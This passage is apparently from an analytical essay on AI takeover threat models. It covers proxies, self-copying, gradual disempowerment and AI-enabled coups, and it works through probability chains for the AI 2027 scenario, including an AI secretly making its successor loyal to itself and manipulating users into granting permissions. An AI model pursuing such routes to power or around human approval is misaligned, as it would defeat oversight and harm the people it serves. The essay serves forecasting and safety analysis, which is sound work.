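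To do this, the AI would need to judge who might rise and give them good advice. Other people would have to support the proxy, and the proxy would have to stay loyal after winning. The German conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 expected to control him, but he pushed them aside within months. Each proxy might also expose the AI. If the AI tries proxies one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of taking power and a 5% chance of revealing the plan, the AI has only a 17% chance of getting a proxy into power before the plan is revealed.

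According to the essay, the first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already expect good things from AI and whose products reach almost a billion people. An AI that won over one of them would gain a great deal, but there are only a few such people, so this is closer to the example with five people than to the one with 10,000. One reader suggested a less demanding version, in which a likeable but not especially intelligent AI brings together several talented people who wouldn't otherwise have cooperated. The AI would need little skill to do this, but it would need unusually devoted followers.

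Making copies of itself gives an AI helpers it doesn't have to recruit. It still needs chips and electricity, which belong to someone else, so it would have to rent them, steal them or have its developer provide them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help. The studies had conflicting results, and both tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. But an AI may not need to escape to get copies. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the developer OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 to do research.

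The last route is for an organisation to deploy the AI as an adviser or administrator. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide what the AI gets this way into a deployment context, affordances and permissions. For an AI that manages a hospital's supplies, the deployment context is the hospital and the task, the affordances include a connection to the ordering system, and the permissions might let it spend up to $5,000 without asking. The hospital decides all three, and the AI's part is to do good work. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances and permissions. But they expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to grant more as well, so the AI might get them without manipulating anybody.

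### Does gaining a position take the power it was meant to supply?

These routes can seem circular. Suppose an AI can't persuade a minister to change a policy, so it decides to become the minister's adviser first. If the minister must approve the appointment, the AI still has to persuade the same minister.

An agent that is unlikely to get a powerful position directly can sometimes reach it in small steps. A new clerk who has no chance of persuading the board to put them in charge of the company can impress a supervisor, get a better job, and then have a chance to impress someone more senior. Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance of getting a powerful post directly. If it could also reach the post in five steps, each with a 60% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, its chance by that route would be about 8%. This only works if each step makes the next one easier, and trust doesn't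 always carry over from one task to another, so a government that lets an AI manage its payroll has little reason to let it manage missiles.

The circle also breaks if an agent can get its first position without social power. An AI that finds a serious security flaw has done something useful whether or not anyone likes the AI, and a company may give it more access as a result. A company that deploys a model to write code has also given it a position for the company's own reasons.

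The circle is hardest to break if every route requires approval from the same few people, who apply the same strict test to everyone. If all access to a weapons system requires the approval of two officers who never take instructions from software, the AI can't gain access by offering them money or good advice. It would have to replace the officers or change the rule, and the people with the power to do that might be easier to persuade. A forecaster can therefore test a plan by listing whose agreement each position requires and checking whether the AI would have enough influence over those people by the time it needed their agreement.

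### Power that people hand over

Some forecasts avoid the circularity because they don't require anyone to have exceptional social skill. According to Uuk and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or fear falling behind, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to oversee.

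Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to function. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't treat them too badly. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies.

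The process needs several institutional steps. Companies let AI make investment and hiring decisions because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. AI then does most of the work, so wages shrink and governments get their revenue from AI instead of from wages. Police forces, ministries and courts also automate, which leaves fewer people who can refuse an order. At each step a person makes a decision, such as signing a contract or approving a budget, usually for a good short-term reason. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as the systems are useful.

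Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not make up for failures in the others. If people lose their wages, the state could support them with payments. But citizens used to have some economic power over the state, and now the state would have economic power over them when it needed them least.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could turn out very well if the AI shares human aims, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling AI, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. Passengers have this control because the airline needs their money, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep similar leverage over an automated economy.

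*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with these problems as they appeared, whereas the danger of a sudden takeover might become obvious only when it was too late. That is a good reason to expect some correction early on, while people can still strike and officials can still refuse. It is a weaker reason to expect correction later, when fewer people have jobs and so fewer can strike.

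*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects more broadly that these scenarios include the forces that speed the process up but leave out those that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries with different laws and welfare systems would also adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely. English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, although some people cite the monarchy as an example of power slipping away quietly.

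Jedlička is probably right that there would be a fight, but the examples don't show who would win. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and they faced soldiers who could at least have refused to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run policing to make protest harder.

As long as AI needs people, any way it could gain power requires help from someone who could refuse. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this relationship as a bargain. In the model, institutions can protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them only while the AI's dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. Once AI can run power stations and chip factories without human workers, its dependence falls to zero and only the potential losses from conflict remain. The paper allows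 one exception, for laws that would still bind the AI after people had lost their leverage, but nobody knows how to write such laws.

### Coups without soldiers

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster way for most people to lose power, which they called an AI-enabled coup. A small group, such as a president's circle or the leaders of an AI company, uses AI systems to seize control of a country. Coups normally need the cooperation of thousands of people, and many fail because soldiers won't fire or officials won't carry out orders. AI systems could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs without refusing orders.

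Such a coup requires at least three institutional conditions. The army or police must have automated so much that the remaining humans can't stop an operation by refusing to take part. The plotters must be able to make the AI loyal to them rather than to the law, either openly, because they are in charge of it, or through secret training. Everyone else must lack AI good enough to detect or resist the plot.

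The main objection is that almost everybody would lose from this, including most of the elite, so they would try to prevent it. Hadshar told Qureshi that the objection is strong but that people may fail to act together, particularly if they rely on biased AI systems to learn what is going on. Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. Elections might continue, and voters might choose whichever candidate offered the best payments, while a few people who controlled the AI decided everything else.

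One possible safeguard is to give several branches of government access to the best AI, so that no single group has it alone. Another is to audit models for secret loyalties. Hadshar points out a drawback of such audits, which is that they would also remove any hidden way to disable the models that a company might want in case a government misused them.

A human coup could easily turn into an AI takeover. Plotters who replace soldiers with AI do so because they want soldiers who can't refuse orders. But they then have to trust the AI completely, since they no longer have enough people to control it. If the AI has its own aims, it gets an army without having to persuade anyone to betray their country.

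### The *AI 2027* sequence as a chain

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* combines these routes. In 2028, after becoming an adviser to most of the government, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries then set up special economic zones, where AI plans everything and the usual regulations don't apply. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month, and eventually the AIs no longer need people.

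We can write this as a chain of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Like the ceiling formula, the table splits each step's probability into two parts. The first is the chance that the AI has any way to succeed, given how much people trust it and what access they allow. The second is the chance that the AI is skilled enough to succeed if there is a way. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the AI Futures Project.

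| Step | People leave a way | The AI's skill is enough | Chance of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee keeps using Agent-4 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Agent-4 secretly makes Agent-5 loyal to itself | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Senior officials come to rely on its advice | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| The military lets it run weapons without human approval | 50% | 80% | 40% |
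| The zones build enough robots to replace people | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| All six steps | 6.2% | 37% | 2.3% |

Suppose the AI becomes more skilled, which halves its chance of falling short at every step, so that 90% becomes 95% and 80% becomes 90%. Its chance of completing the whole sequence rises from 2.3% to 3.9%. Now suppose the AI stays the same but people become more trusting, which halves the chance at each step that they leave it no way to proceed. Its chance of completing the sequence rises from 2.3% to 11%. With perfect skill, the AI would succeed only 6.2% of the time, compared with 37% with unlimited trust and access.

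One firm refusal can also make the whole sequence much less likely. If an outside laboratory had to approve Agent-5 before the committee could give it more autonomy, the 70% in that row might fall to 10%. The whole sequence would then have a 0.3% chance of happening, and even perfect skill would raise this only to 0.9%, unless the AI found a way to bypass the laboratory.

Access matters more here because the table assumes that skill is already high and trust is not. This fits the AI Futures Project's remark that a typical lobbyist's political skill would be enough for the story. If a lobbyist could get these people to agree, being much more persuasive would make little difference. But if the two columns of figures were swapped, so that people were trusting and the tasks were hard, extra skill would raise the result to 11% and extra trust only to 3.9%. A company might be in this situation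 if it gives its AI every permission it asks for, but the AI still can't design a successor without making mistakes.

The order can also change if skill affects trust. Officials may rely on Agent-5 because its advice is good, and generals may give it weapons because they fear what a rival's AI could do. Suppose the same improvement in skill also halves the chance that people leave Agent-5 no way to proceed at each of the last four steps, where they have already seen what it can do. The result is 11%, as high as if people had become more trusting for some other reason. With this effect at all six steps, the result would be 18%. Much of the disagreement about takeover is about this link between skill and trust. Sceptics think people will withhold some permissions from even a very useful AI, while believers think anyone who does so will lose to a competitor who doesn't.

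Skill would matter even more if the AI could secretly build its own weapons instead of relying on the generals, but it would need skill in engineering, not in persuasion or leadership.

Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of stages also tends to produce estimates that are too low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimated the success of a cyberattack in two ways, and multiplying the stages together gave about a seventh of the figure based on more direct evidence. Multiplying can give too low an estimate because an agent that fails at one stage may try again or take another route. If an AI had ten independent routes to power, each with a 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 21%. The routes in a real country wouldn't be fully independent, though, because many would depend on the same officials.

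The steps within a chain aren't independent either. Suppose a country's institutions are either trusting, and leave the AI a way forward 90% of the time at each step, or cautious, and do so 40% of the time, and we think both are equally likely. The average is 65% per step, which would give the AI a 7.5% chance of getting through six steps if they were independent. The correct figure is 27%, because trusting institutions let the AI through all six steps 53% of the time and cautious ones almost never do. A forecaster who sees one careless decision should therefore expect more. A real company's response to its first serious warning about a model would likewise be evidence about every later step.
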